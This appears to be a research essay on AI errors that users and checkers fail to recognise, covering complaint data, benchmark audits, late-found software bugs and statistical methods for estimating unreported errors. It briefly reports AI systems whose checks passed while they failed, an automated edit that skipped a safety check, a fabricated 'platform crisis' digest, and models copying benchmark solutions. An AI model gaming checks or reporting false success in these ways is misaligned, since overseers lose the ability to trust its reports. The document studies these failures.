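Potts and Sudhof also compared fields, using a statistic that measures how much more often two labels occur together than if they were unrelated. Among the ten most common fields, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. They think this is because code is easy to verify and many of the people asking about it are experts, who can spot mistakes and are inclined to say so. They suggest worrying more about fields with few visible failures, since users there may not be identifying the errors.

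This fits premise 3, that fields differ in how well their checkers can recognize errors, but expertise may be only part of the reason. When a program crashes, the user can paste the error message into the chat without understanding it. The school official's code ran without a warning, so his conversation would have ended without a complaint even in this field. Programmers may also have longer conversations, and so more chances to react. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that the differences between fields are weaker in the plain proportions.

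Their second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), looks at the users themselves. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a month from a larger WildChat collection, covering May 2023 to July 2025. They removed two unusual groups, one built around a viral image-prompting recipe and the other apparently from a chatbot in an online game, which left 20,969 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skillfully each user handled the AI, and the models from the first study labeled the failures. The published rates are as follows.

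| Per 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a failure | 24 | 64 |
| Visible failure | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failure | 21 | 14 |
| Mixed | 1 | 12 |

The most fluent users had failures less than three times as often as the least fluent, but visible failures about 13 times as often. Potts and Sudhof attribute the higher failure rate to harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, against 1.5 for the least fluent. But most of the gap in complaints exists because the least fluent users don't complain when the AI fails. A company that judged its product by complaints would therefore greatly overestimate how much worse it serves its most fluent users than its least fluent ones.

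This result is partly circular. Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency from the same conversations, and it counted refining an answer over several messages as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign against it. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore likely to get a higher rating for objecting. The study also measured skill with AI rather than knowledge of the subject, which is what the school official lacked.

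A statistical model in the same study controlled for conversation length, task complexity and field of use. Fluency was still associated with more visible failures, although the circularity remains. Among failed conversations that were otherwise similar, users were less likely to react when the task was more complex. If people are giving newer models harder work, as premise 4 supposes, this would lower the share of failures that users complain about. The logs can't show whether users failed to recognize the errors or had just stopped replying. The complexity ratings also came from an AI model.

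The mix of users can also change. In these logs, the share of users with minimal fluency rose over time, while the share with high fluency stayed low and steady. The rise was modest after the researchers removed the game chatbot, and WildChat's users aren't typical of users in general. But if a service attracts more beginners, complaints per failure will probably fall even if the model and the existing users stay the same.

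### Errors that users fix without telling anyone

Some users recognize an error, correct it and carry on. This is *silent repair*, and no register records the error.

Doctors make many edits to notes drafted by AI. The software listens to the appointment and writes a draft, which the doctor revises before it goes into the patient's record. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine, Medical Center. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and were drafted by two commercial systems. A program that compares texts word by word found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, about nine per note.

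The researchers grouped these changes into 713 passages and coded them by topic. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. (A passage could cover several topics.) Changes of tone or degree of certainty were much rarer. In one example, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Clinicians also changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit, and replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood panel came back negative.

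If the company that sold the system counted only formal reports, it would probably hear about very few of these changes. The company would consider a wrong dose in a draft an escaped error, because it got past the company's testing and reached a customer, even though the hospital caught it in review. The two organizations could honestly give very different accounts of how well the system works.

Not all 1,804 edits can be counted as errors. Some added detail that a specialist wants and the draft had left out, and others moved text into the right section. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they had no recordings of the appointments or explanations from the clinicians. The sample included only edited notes, so it can't show what share of all drafts needed correction.

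Edits don't show which errors a clinician missed, either. In Biro's study, some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. A fall in edits, like a fall in complaints, could therefore mean that the drafts improved or that clinicians read them less carefully. Guo and colleagues did not measure changes over time, and they say that editing habits may shift as users gain experience.

The clinician's edit may also be the last good chance to catch the error, because she was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers. Later readers have only the note. Guo and colleagues warn that a wrong detail in an otherwise plausible note is hard for these readers to detect and can spread if someone copies it into later notes.

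### Ratings, and prompts that users have flagged

A developer can also ask its users whether an answer was good. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new model, gives an example of why this is risky. Asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason, the older model named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason, and explained at length why it mattered. A baseball fan would see the mistake immediately, but someone who asked because he hadn't been following the sport might well rate the answer highly.

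Much of the user feedback described in OpenAI's announcement concerns needless refusals, preachy disclaimers and an overbearing tone. Users judge these well because they can recognize them without outside knowledge. Ratings can therefore help a company make its chatbot more pleasant while providing little evidence of whether its answers are true. Potts and Sudhof recommend designing products that encourage people to question the output, and concede that this may make users less satisfied in the moment. A company that followed their advice could get lower ratings and more complaints as its users got better at catching errors.

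OpenAI also collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and tests new models on them. This is a better use of field reports than counting them, because an evaluator checks the new model's whole answer and can find errors that the original user overlooked. OpenAI reported results from these tests for several models in 2026. It said GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its whole answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. The GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's account of its safety tests, reports that claims were 23% more likely to be correct but that answers contained an error only 3% less often.

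OpenAI attributes the gap between 23% and 3% to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. Suppose the old model made 40 claims per answer and 2% were false. If errors are independent, about 55% of its answers would contain at least one. If the rate of false claims were 23% lower in a new model, but it made 50 claims per answer, that share would fall only to 54%. Readers would see nearly as many false statements as before, spread through a longer text. That could make each one harder to find, much as clinicians may struggle to find errors in a large block of notes.

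A conversation enters the flagged set only if a user recognized an error and flagged it. The set therefore omits conversations in which the user believed everything, as the school official did, and those in which the user noticed a mistake but left without flagging it. OpenAI acknowledges that the flagged conversations are not representative of all use. A developer who improved a model only on this set would fix the visible errors first, as premise 4 supposes.

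The set can also make a new model look better than it is. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even the old model would avoid some of the flagged errors on a second try. A fair comparison needs fresh answers from both models.

Some launches make it possible to check whether flagged errors get fixed before others, because OpenAI also tested the models on other difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, describes tests on three sets of prompts: flagged conversations, conversations with many factual claims, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls high-stakes.

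| Model | Reduction in factual errors on flagged conversations | Reduction on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | 22.5% | 26.8% (high-stakes) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | 9.6% | 19.7% (high-stakes) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 30% | over 60% (high-stakes), about 30% (fact-heavy) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | about 60% on both |

The flagged conversations did not improve most in any of these comparisons, as they should have if OpenAI were mainly fixing what users complained about. This counts somewhat against the idea that errors visible to users are fixed first, but it isn't decisive, because the high-stakes prompts may also contain many errors that users would have caught. Also, an AI model with web access did the grading for GPT-5.6. It can look up a drug dose or a court ruling, but it won't find a web page showing that a school authority assigned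 its reading program school by school. If the new models make more errors of that sort, the grader will miss them too.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 for deceptive behavior on prompts that it describes as representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4, even though it had improved on the flagged conversations. OpenAI suspects that its method of removing personal details from the prompts produced false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and says it will investigate. The apparent increase may not be real, but OpenAI would not have seen it from the flagged conversations alone.

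## Errors found long after release in software, benchmarks and published analysis

A user usually judges an answer within minutes of reading it. But the answer may be kept, and years later someone with more time, more knowledge or a better tool can find errors that all the earlier checkers missed.

Errors found late give a minimum for the number that earlier checkers missed. Suppose reviewers find 10 errors in a document, and a better checker later finds 30 more. The reviewers missed at least 30, so they caught at most 25% of the errors (10 of 40), and less if the better checker also missed some. This assumes that the 30 are real errors and were already in the document when the reviewers checked it.

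### Benchmarks with faulty answers

A *benchmark* is a set of problems, with an answer key or automatic tests, that developers use to evaluate AI models. In 2026, several organizations rechecked well-known benchmarks and found that many problems were faulty.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses real requests to fix or improve open-source software. The model reads each request and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

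OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the request. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that wrote a correct function under another name would fail.

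OpenAI audited only problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had faults that three experts had let through.

These faults were hard to notice because a correct solution that fails a bad test looks like a wrong solution in the results. While models failed most problems, nobody had much reason to question another failure. OpenAI became suspicious when the best scores slowed, rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included an option that the tests required but the request did not. The option apparently came from its training data.

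OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A day later, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) described an audit of 100 random problems from it, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the feature that the model was supposed to build. One set required the model to reproduce a bug from the original programmers' code, which made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of".

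OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as deeply, so the true share could well be higher.

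Someone had therefore recognized the problem about five months before OpenAI acknowledged it. A commenter on the blog post says he audited the whole benchmark and raised the issue with its maintainers, but got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, before OpenAI's retraction, the company Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

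### Why the audits mostly find good answers marked wrong

Only tests that are too lenient produce evaluation failures as defined here, because they approve bad work. They are harder to discover than tests that are so strict they reject good work, because developers have a reason to investigate when their model fails and less reason to when it passes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

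*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit with the same bias. Physicists checked six benchmarks because the low scores didn't match what physicists said about using the models at work. In the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model had made a mistake on only four. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6*P*/18, which is the same number.

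The physicists checked only the answers marked wrong, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. This reverse form of verification bias meant that their corrections were almost bound to raise the scores. They went further with a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems written by specialists, repairing 29 and discarding one.

### When a random sample isn't enough

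In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson report in *FrontierMath* (2024) that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and others then reviewed a random subsample. The second reviews found errors in about one problem in 20.

The second reviews used a random sample but still underestimated the error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

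If 42% of the problems were also faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught at most about one faulty problem in eight. This estimate is rough because the benchmark changed in between and Epoch may have counted smaller errors in 2026. But bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain why the reviewers found so few. Even if they had checked only 20 problems, the chance of finding no more than one faulty problem would have been less than 1 in 3,000.

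Even a random sample underestimates the error rate if the people checking it can't recognize the errors or don't spend long enough on each problem to find them.

FrontierMath's faults also persisted because few people could look for them. Most of the problems are private, and at launch no model solved more than 2% of them, so a wrong answer key rarely affected a score. But errors in public problems can go unreported too. The blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example contained a nonsensical formula. A reader spotted it in five minutes, yet apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since Epoch published the problem. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, but thought that models had still interpreted the formula as intended.

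Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores but left the models' rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore still a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics, though a poor guide to how good each one was.

AI checkers can find errors that human reviewers missed. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare each benchmark task's instructions, reference solution and grading script. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, whose 102 tasks had been through several rounds of expert review, and its creators confirmed all 12. One task was to analyze a heart recording taken at 1,000 readings per second, but the reference solution used a file recorded at 100. Tu and colleagues suggest that creators get attached to their own solution and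 don't notice what they've left unsaid.

Experts had already found 24 faults in a second benchmark. Five AI models between them exactly identified 20 of these and missed or only partly identified the other four, so a more capable checker can still miss faults that an earlier one caught.

### How long bugs stay hidden in software

Software gives the best data on how long errors stay hidden, because many projects record every change. When programmers fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they usually name the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these labels to trace 125,183 bugs, which went undiscovered for 2.1 years on average and 20.7 years at most. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* adds that the median was 0.7 years and that developers found 86.5% of the bugs within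 five years.

Those figures cover only the bugs that somebody found. A kernel bug introduced in 2010 that nobody has noticed isn't in the data. The records also start in 2005. LWN, a Linux news site, notes that one recent release fixed two bugs present since the start of those records, and both could be older.

The choice of bugs also affects the average. When Qu looked only at bugs fixed in 2025, the average was 2.8 years, according to FAUN.dev's *There are kernel bugs in your system that won't be found*. The same article reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, and presents this as faster discovery. Developers may really have become faster. But any bug from 2022 that takes ten years to surface is still missing from the total, which makes the share of quick discoveries look too large. (This is the problem that corrections for delay try to fix.)

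### Old bugs that AI systems found

In January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, fixed twelve previously unknown security flaws. An AI system built by the company AISLE had found all twelve, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). The finders date three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000, in an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. Experts had audited the code for over two decades, and computers had spent millions of hours feeding it malformed inputs to see if it would break.

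Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that the model found 271 unknown security flaws in Firefox 150, some of them up to 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April 2026, up from the previous monthly record of 76 in March.

The number of security bugs recorded in Firefox rose more than fivefold in a month, mainly because the recognition rate rose. Firefox probably became safer even as the count went up, because Mozilla was fixing flaws that had been there for years.

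AI systems also find bugs differently from people. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) classified bug reports from open-source projects by how each bug was first discovered. When an AI system made the discovery, 51.5% of reports came from reading the source code and only 13.9% from using the software. Among reports without AI involvement, 65.7% came from using the software. An AI system can find a dormant bug that people would mostly notice only once it caused trouble.

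This may not work equally well for all errors. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known security flaws. On average, they found 73.1% of the memory errors, such as reading data outside the memory a program is allowed to use, but only 51.5% of the logic errors. Every reviewer missed the same 23 flaws, 13 of them logic errors. Many of the logic errors came from one difficult project. In the other projects, every reviewer still did worse on logic errors than on memory errors, though several of those differences could be due to chance.

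A plausible reason is that a memory error is wrong in any software, but whether code contains a logic error depends on what the code is supposed to do. The school analysis contains a logic error, because its code would be correct if the authority had assigned pupils to the program individually.

Tests on known flaws also leave out any flaw that nobody has found. The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, say that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent fixes. All of those bugs had passed human review, so the set excludes the bugs that human reviewers caught and kept out of the kernel. So it isn't a fair basis for the developers' claim that Sashiko is better than human reviewers in some sense. The set also excludes bugs that neither people nor software have found yet.

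Errors discovered late count toward the minimum only if they are real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only a few months earlier, open-source developers mostly regarded AI bug reports as unwanted slop, because the reports took much less effort to produce than to check. *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI systems are still worse at confirming their findings than at finding or fixing bugs. It mentions an OpenAI tool that reported over 11,000 critical or high-severity findings in 1.2 million code changes, a total that can't serve as a minimum until someone has confirmed the findings.

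Mozilla dealt with this by having the AI write and run a test for each suspected flaw. That works well when a flaw makes the browser misbehave in a way a test can detect. There is no equivalent test for the wrong standard error, because it doesn't make the program do anything unusual.

### Errors in code that AI systems helped write

It's too early to reliably estimate how long bugs in AI-written code stay hidden. Companies began accepting large amounts of code from AI agents only around 2025, so a bug that takes 2.1 years to surface would usually still be undiscovered. A study today would mostly find the bugs that surfaced quickly, and might wrongly conclude that bugs in AI-written code are easy to find.

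*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that Wu built with Claude's help. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing news digests, and sent the results to Wu's chat apps. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while its automatic checks reported no problem. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

In one incident, a request failed and the system saved the error messages instead of notes. The language model that read them wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. In another, an automated tool made the same faulty edit to eight programs. The edit caused each program to skip its new safety check, but every test still passed.

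The system's 4,286 tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because Wu excluded any problem that a test had caught in time. A person discovered around 70% of the incidents by noticing that something seemed wrong with the output. For example, a digest seemed shallow, or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu had built the assistant and knew what its output should look like, so an ordinary customer would probably have noticed less. Wu says the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

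In the 13-hour incident, the assistant stopped answering altogether, which any user would notice. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive were failing. The diagnostic tools didn't have permission to look at the cause and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. According to Wu, how long a failure lasts depends less on the complexity of the code than on how far the failure is from anyone watching.

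Wu acknowledges that the sample leaves out any failures that nobody had discovered by the end of the study. The system had also been running only since early March 2026, so no failure could have lasted much more than three months by then. These figures therefore can't show whether some would have lasted for years.

Wu also found that the automatic audit that existed at the time could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents. With the checks added afterward, it would have blocked at least partial repeats of 13. Automatic checks are good at catching the kinds of errors that somebody has already recognized.

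In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of a broader set of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that no alert exposed them and they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj separates failures that no available measurement could have detected from those that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. Most of the failures in deployed systems were of the second kind. This is only partly encouraging, because failures that no measurement can detect are less likely to become public.

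### A spreadsheet and an invented book

Published analyses resemble the school case more than software does, because a wrong conclusion doesn't cause a crash. Two well-known cases show what it took for someone to recognize the errors.

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since the Second World War. Politicians who wanted to cut spending cited the paper widely. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet. Its formula for the average left out five countries. In April 2013, he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published a corrected average of 2.2% growth.

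Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could have seen the missing rows, but finding them required a reader prepared to redo the calculation and authors willing to share the file. A growth rate of −0.1% was plausible enough not to raise suspicion by itself.

The famous spreadsheet mistake accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two averages. Most of the difference came from excluding some years of data and from the weight given to each country. New Zealand had five years of high debt, but the calculation included only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and gave that one year as much weight as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended their other choices. People can disagree indefinitely about whether a weighting is reasonable, even if it affects the answer more than a clear mistake such as a missing row.

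In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte about the computer system the government uses to penalize welfare recipients. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. He found more references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The government department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

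Rudge recognized the error because he knew the supposed author and her field. If the report had cited a real book and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, he would have had to read the book and argue with Deloitte about what it meant. Few people would do that, and a disagreement over interpretation probably wouldn't have led to a refund. Rudge pointed out that the corrected version replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. But he examined those claims only because the invented references had given him a reason to.

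As with court briefs, one case can't show how many reports combine wrong inferences with genuine references. It does show that the error people recognize and correct first may not be the important one.

### Do consequences eventually expose errors?

The strongest reason for trusting field records is that errors that matter have consequences. A badly designed bridge cracks, and a company that relies on a bad forecast loses money. If an error never causes trouble that anybody notices, perhaps it wasn't important.

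This argument works well for many uses of AI. If an AI system writes payroll software that underpays everyone by 5%, the effect appears within a month and recurs every month. Employees know what they should have been paid and can trace the shortfall to the payroll, so the error is very unlikely to last long, even if no one at the company can read the code.

The argument depends on all of those conditions. Frequent use exposes an error only if the error has frequent effects. OpenSSL has been in constant use for decades, but three of its flaws survived for more than 25 years, apparently because ordinary use didn't trigger them in a way that anyone noticed.

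To recognize an error, people must also connect its effects to the right cause. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was ordinary software rather than AI. From 1999 onward, it produced false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. The consequences were severe and kept recurring, but the Post Office treated the system's figures as correct and blamed the people who ran the branches. Horizon's errors were recorded as thefts, and, as Bajaj recounts, more than 700 of these people were wrongly prosecuted.

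When an outcome has many causes, observing it may not reveal an error in an earlier analysis. Economic growth after 2010 depended on interest rates, trade, banking crises and much else, so three years of new data did not show that Reinhart and Rogoff's average was wrong. Herndon found the mistake by redoing the calculation.

In the school example, acting on the error also makes it harder to find. If the authority believes the analysis, it will probably extend the reading program to all 40 schools, leaving no schools without the program for comparison.

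Errors like this can do harm even when they stay hidden. If the program has no effect, the authority still pays for it every year and the pupils go without whatever else the money could have bought, but nobody will complain about missing it.

The late discoveries can't be used to measure how much AI use resembles the payroll and how much resembles the school analysis, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found.

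### Checking the newest models

Epoch could use AI models from 2026 to check problems from 2024, but nobody can check the latest model's output this way because no stronger model exists yet.

A company could keep a sample of a model's output and have the model's successor check it later. In the tests of AI code review, GPT-6 Sol found 58 known flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found. The later check would give the company a better minimum count of the older model's errors, but only after people had acted on the output. The company also wouldn't learn much about the newer model's errors if that model makes different mistakes.

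The company may not have to wait, because some errors come from missing information rather than a lack of ability. A model no stronger than the one that wrote the school analysis might well find the mistake if it had the document describing how the authority assigned the program. More time can also help, since a second model could spend an hour on an answer that the first produced in a minute. However, a checker of the same kind may have the same weaknesses. Wu had a language model review the assistant's output every day. The reviewer caught some real problems, but it also had a bug and reported that a text was cut off when it wasn't.

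So far, people have usually been able to confirm an error once an AI system has pointed it out. Mathematicians could check the flaws in FrontierMath, and engineers could check the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, even though earlier reviewers had missed them. People don't have to trust the AI system's judgment as long as confirming an error is much easier than finding it, but confirming may not stay that easy for the hardest work of the newest models.

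A computer can mechanically check a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, so errors can be caught however much more capable the author is than the reader. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems that uses this method. The method works only if the problem is stated correctly in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch warns that errors may remain. The method still helps, because a person can check a short statement more easily than a long proof.

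A computer could check the arithmetic in the school analysis in the same way. But the check would assume that the pupils are independent, and someone who knew how the authority had assigned the program would still have to notice that they aren't.

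## Ways to estimate the errors nobody reported

An organization can estimate how many analyses like the school official's it has accepted by auditing a random sample of outputs, comparing what two reviewers find, planting errors of its own, or tracking what happened after people used the outputs. Each method depends on an assumption that can be wrong without the results showing it.

### Auditing a random sample

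In a random audit, the organization picks outputs at random from everything the AI system produced, whether or not anybody complained. Auditors then judge each one with more time, expertise or information than the original user had.

If the auditors check 300 outputs and find no errors, the error rate may still be above zero. If 1% of all outputs were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the organization can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives approximately the same limit. By this rule, showing that fewer than 1 output in 10,000 is faulty takes 30,000 outputs with no errors, which is more than most organizations could pay experts to read.

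The bound of 1% also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only half, a 2% error rate looks like 1%, so the bound rises to about 2%. If they catch one error in eight, the most that FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught, the bound rises to 8%. If they can't recognize any of the errors, the audit gives no bound.

Auditors also raise false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If similar auditors check a batch in which a share *e* of the outputs is faulty, they will flag 0.44*e* + 0.10(1 − *e*) of it. If they flag 13.4% of the batch, *e* is 10%. But if their false-alarm rate is 12% instead, only about 4% of the outputs are faulty. The organization therefore has to know its auditors' error rates quite precisely, and the audit itself doesn't measure them.

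Two people can inspect the same items. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that knowing which defects both found should make the estimate more precise.

### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the higher the estimate. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections, where each reviewer's findings serve as a catch.

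Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of outputs and another, working separately, finds 30. They have 20 in common. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 30 errors should then be half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Between them they found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain.

Now suppose the outputs contain another 60 errors that neither reviewer can recognize. The true total is 120, but the reviewers still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, so the formula still gives 60. Nothing in the data shows that the estimate misses half of the errors.

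The estimate can be far too low even if every error is recognizable in principle. Suppose there are 50 obvious errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors and 32.5 are found by both, so the formula gives about 62 instead of 100. Obvious errors dominate both lists, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers specialize. If one checks mainly citations and the other mainly statistics, they might have only 2 errors in common, and the formula would give 600.

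Statisticians have more elaborate versions of this method. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists four, classified by whether some bugs are harder to find than others and whether some testers are better at finding them. These versions can allow for subtle errors if reviewers catch at least a few of them, but they need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

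An experiment with AI reviewers allows a rough test of the basic formula, because the true number of errors is known. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together caught 64 of the errors (42.7%), and about 52% of those 64 were caught by both. From those figures the formula would give a total of roughly 71, less than half the actual number.

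When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, the pair caught 56.7% of the errors and overlapped less, and the formula would give roughly 100. A different kind of reviewer improves the estimate, but it is still a third too low. (This calculation is mine to the extent that it combines Song's figures, and the overlaps may not come from exactly the same pairs of reviews.)

 

Song could not confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited, and left out one run in which most of the findings also appeared in the script that wrote the files.

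### Planting errors among the genuine ones

The experiments described earlier used planted errors to measure how well people check. In the 1970s, software testers began using planted errors to estimate how many genuine bugs remained in a program, a method they called *error seeding*. They added known bugs, had reviewers search the program, and assumed that reviewers would find the same share of the genuine bugs as of the planted ones.

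Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 20 genuine ones. They caught 80% of the planted errors. If they also caught 80% of the genuine errors, there were 25 in total and five remain. But they would get the same results if genuine errors were harder to find and they caught only 40% of them, in which case there were 50 and 30 remain.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and then rate AI critiques of it, partly on whether the critiques caught those bugs. As in the earlier experiments, the contractors could insert only errors they understood.

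Investigators can make the test more realistic by using errors that people made by accident. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Google's tool found 89.7% of the errors, while a single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half. The paper concludes that nearly all of the retracted papers' authors would have caught their error with the tool. That may be right, but people had already recognized all of these errors without the tool.

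Seeding is probably most useful for checking the auditors in a random audit. If the organization mixes 50 planted errors into the 300 outputs and the auditors find 25, it has a reason to use the 2% bound instead of the 1% bound. It also needs to keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches a user.

### Following what happened afterward

*Outcome linkage* connects each AI output to a later result that somebody recorded for another reason, as screening programs do when they count interval cancers. Investigators then compare these results with those of similar cases that people handled without the AI system.

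Suppose an emergency department tests an AI system that advises doctors on which patients can safely go home. The department randomly assigns 10,000 patients to doctors who get the AI's advice and 10,000 to doctors who don't. National records later show that 120 patients in the AI group had a serious emergency at home within a week, compared with 80 in the other group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14, so a difference of 40 is fairly strong evidence that the advice did harm. The hospital still can't tell which of the 120 emergencies the advice caused.

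The random assignment is essential because, if doctors had asked the AI system only about difficult patients, the extra emergencies might simply reflect how ill those patients were. Once every doctor uses the system, the hospital has no comparison group left.

Even a well-run comparison measures only the difference between the groups. If doctors overlook the same rare condition with or without AI advice, the difference in harm is zero. Like a count of interval cancers, the comparison also misses harm that appears too late or leaves no record.

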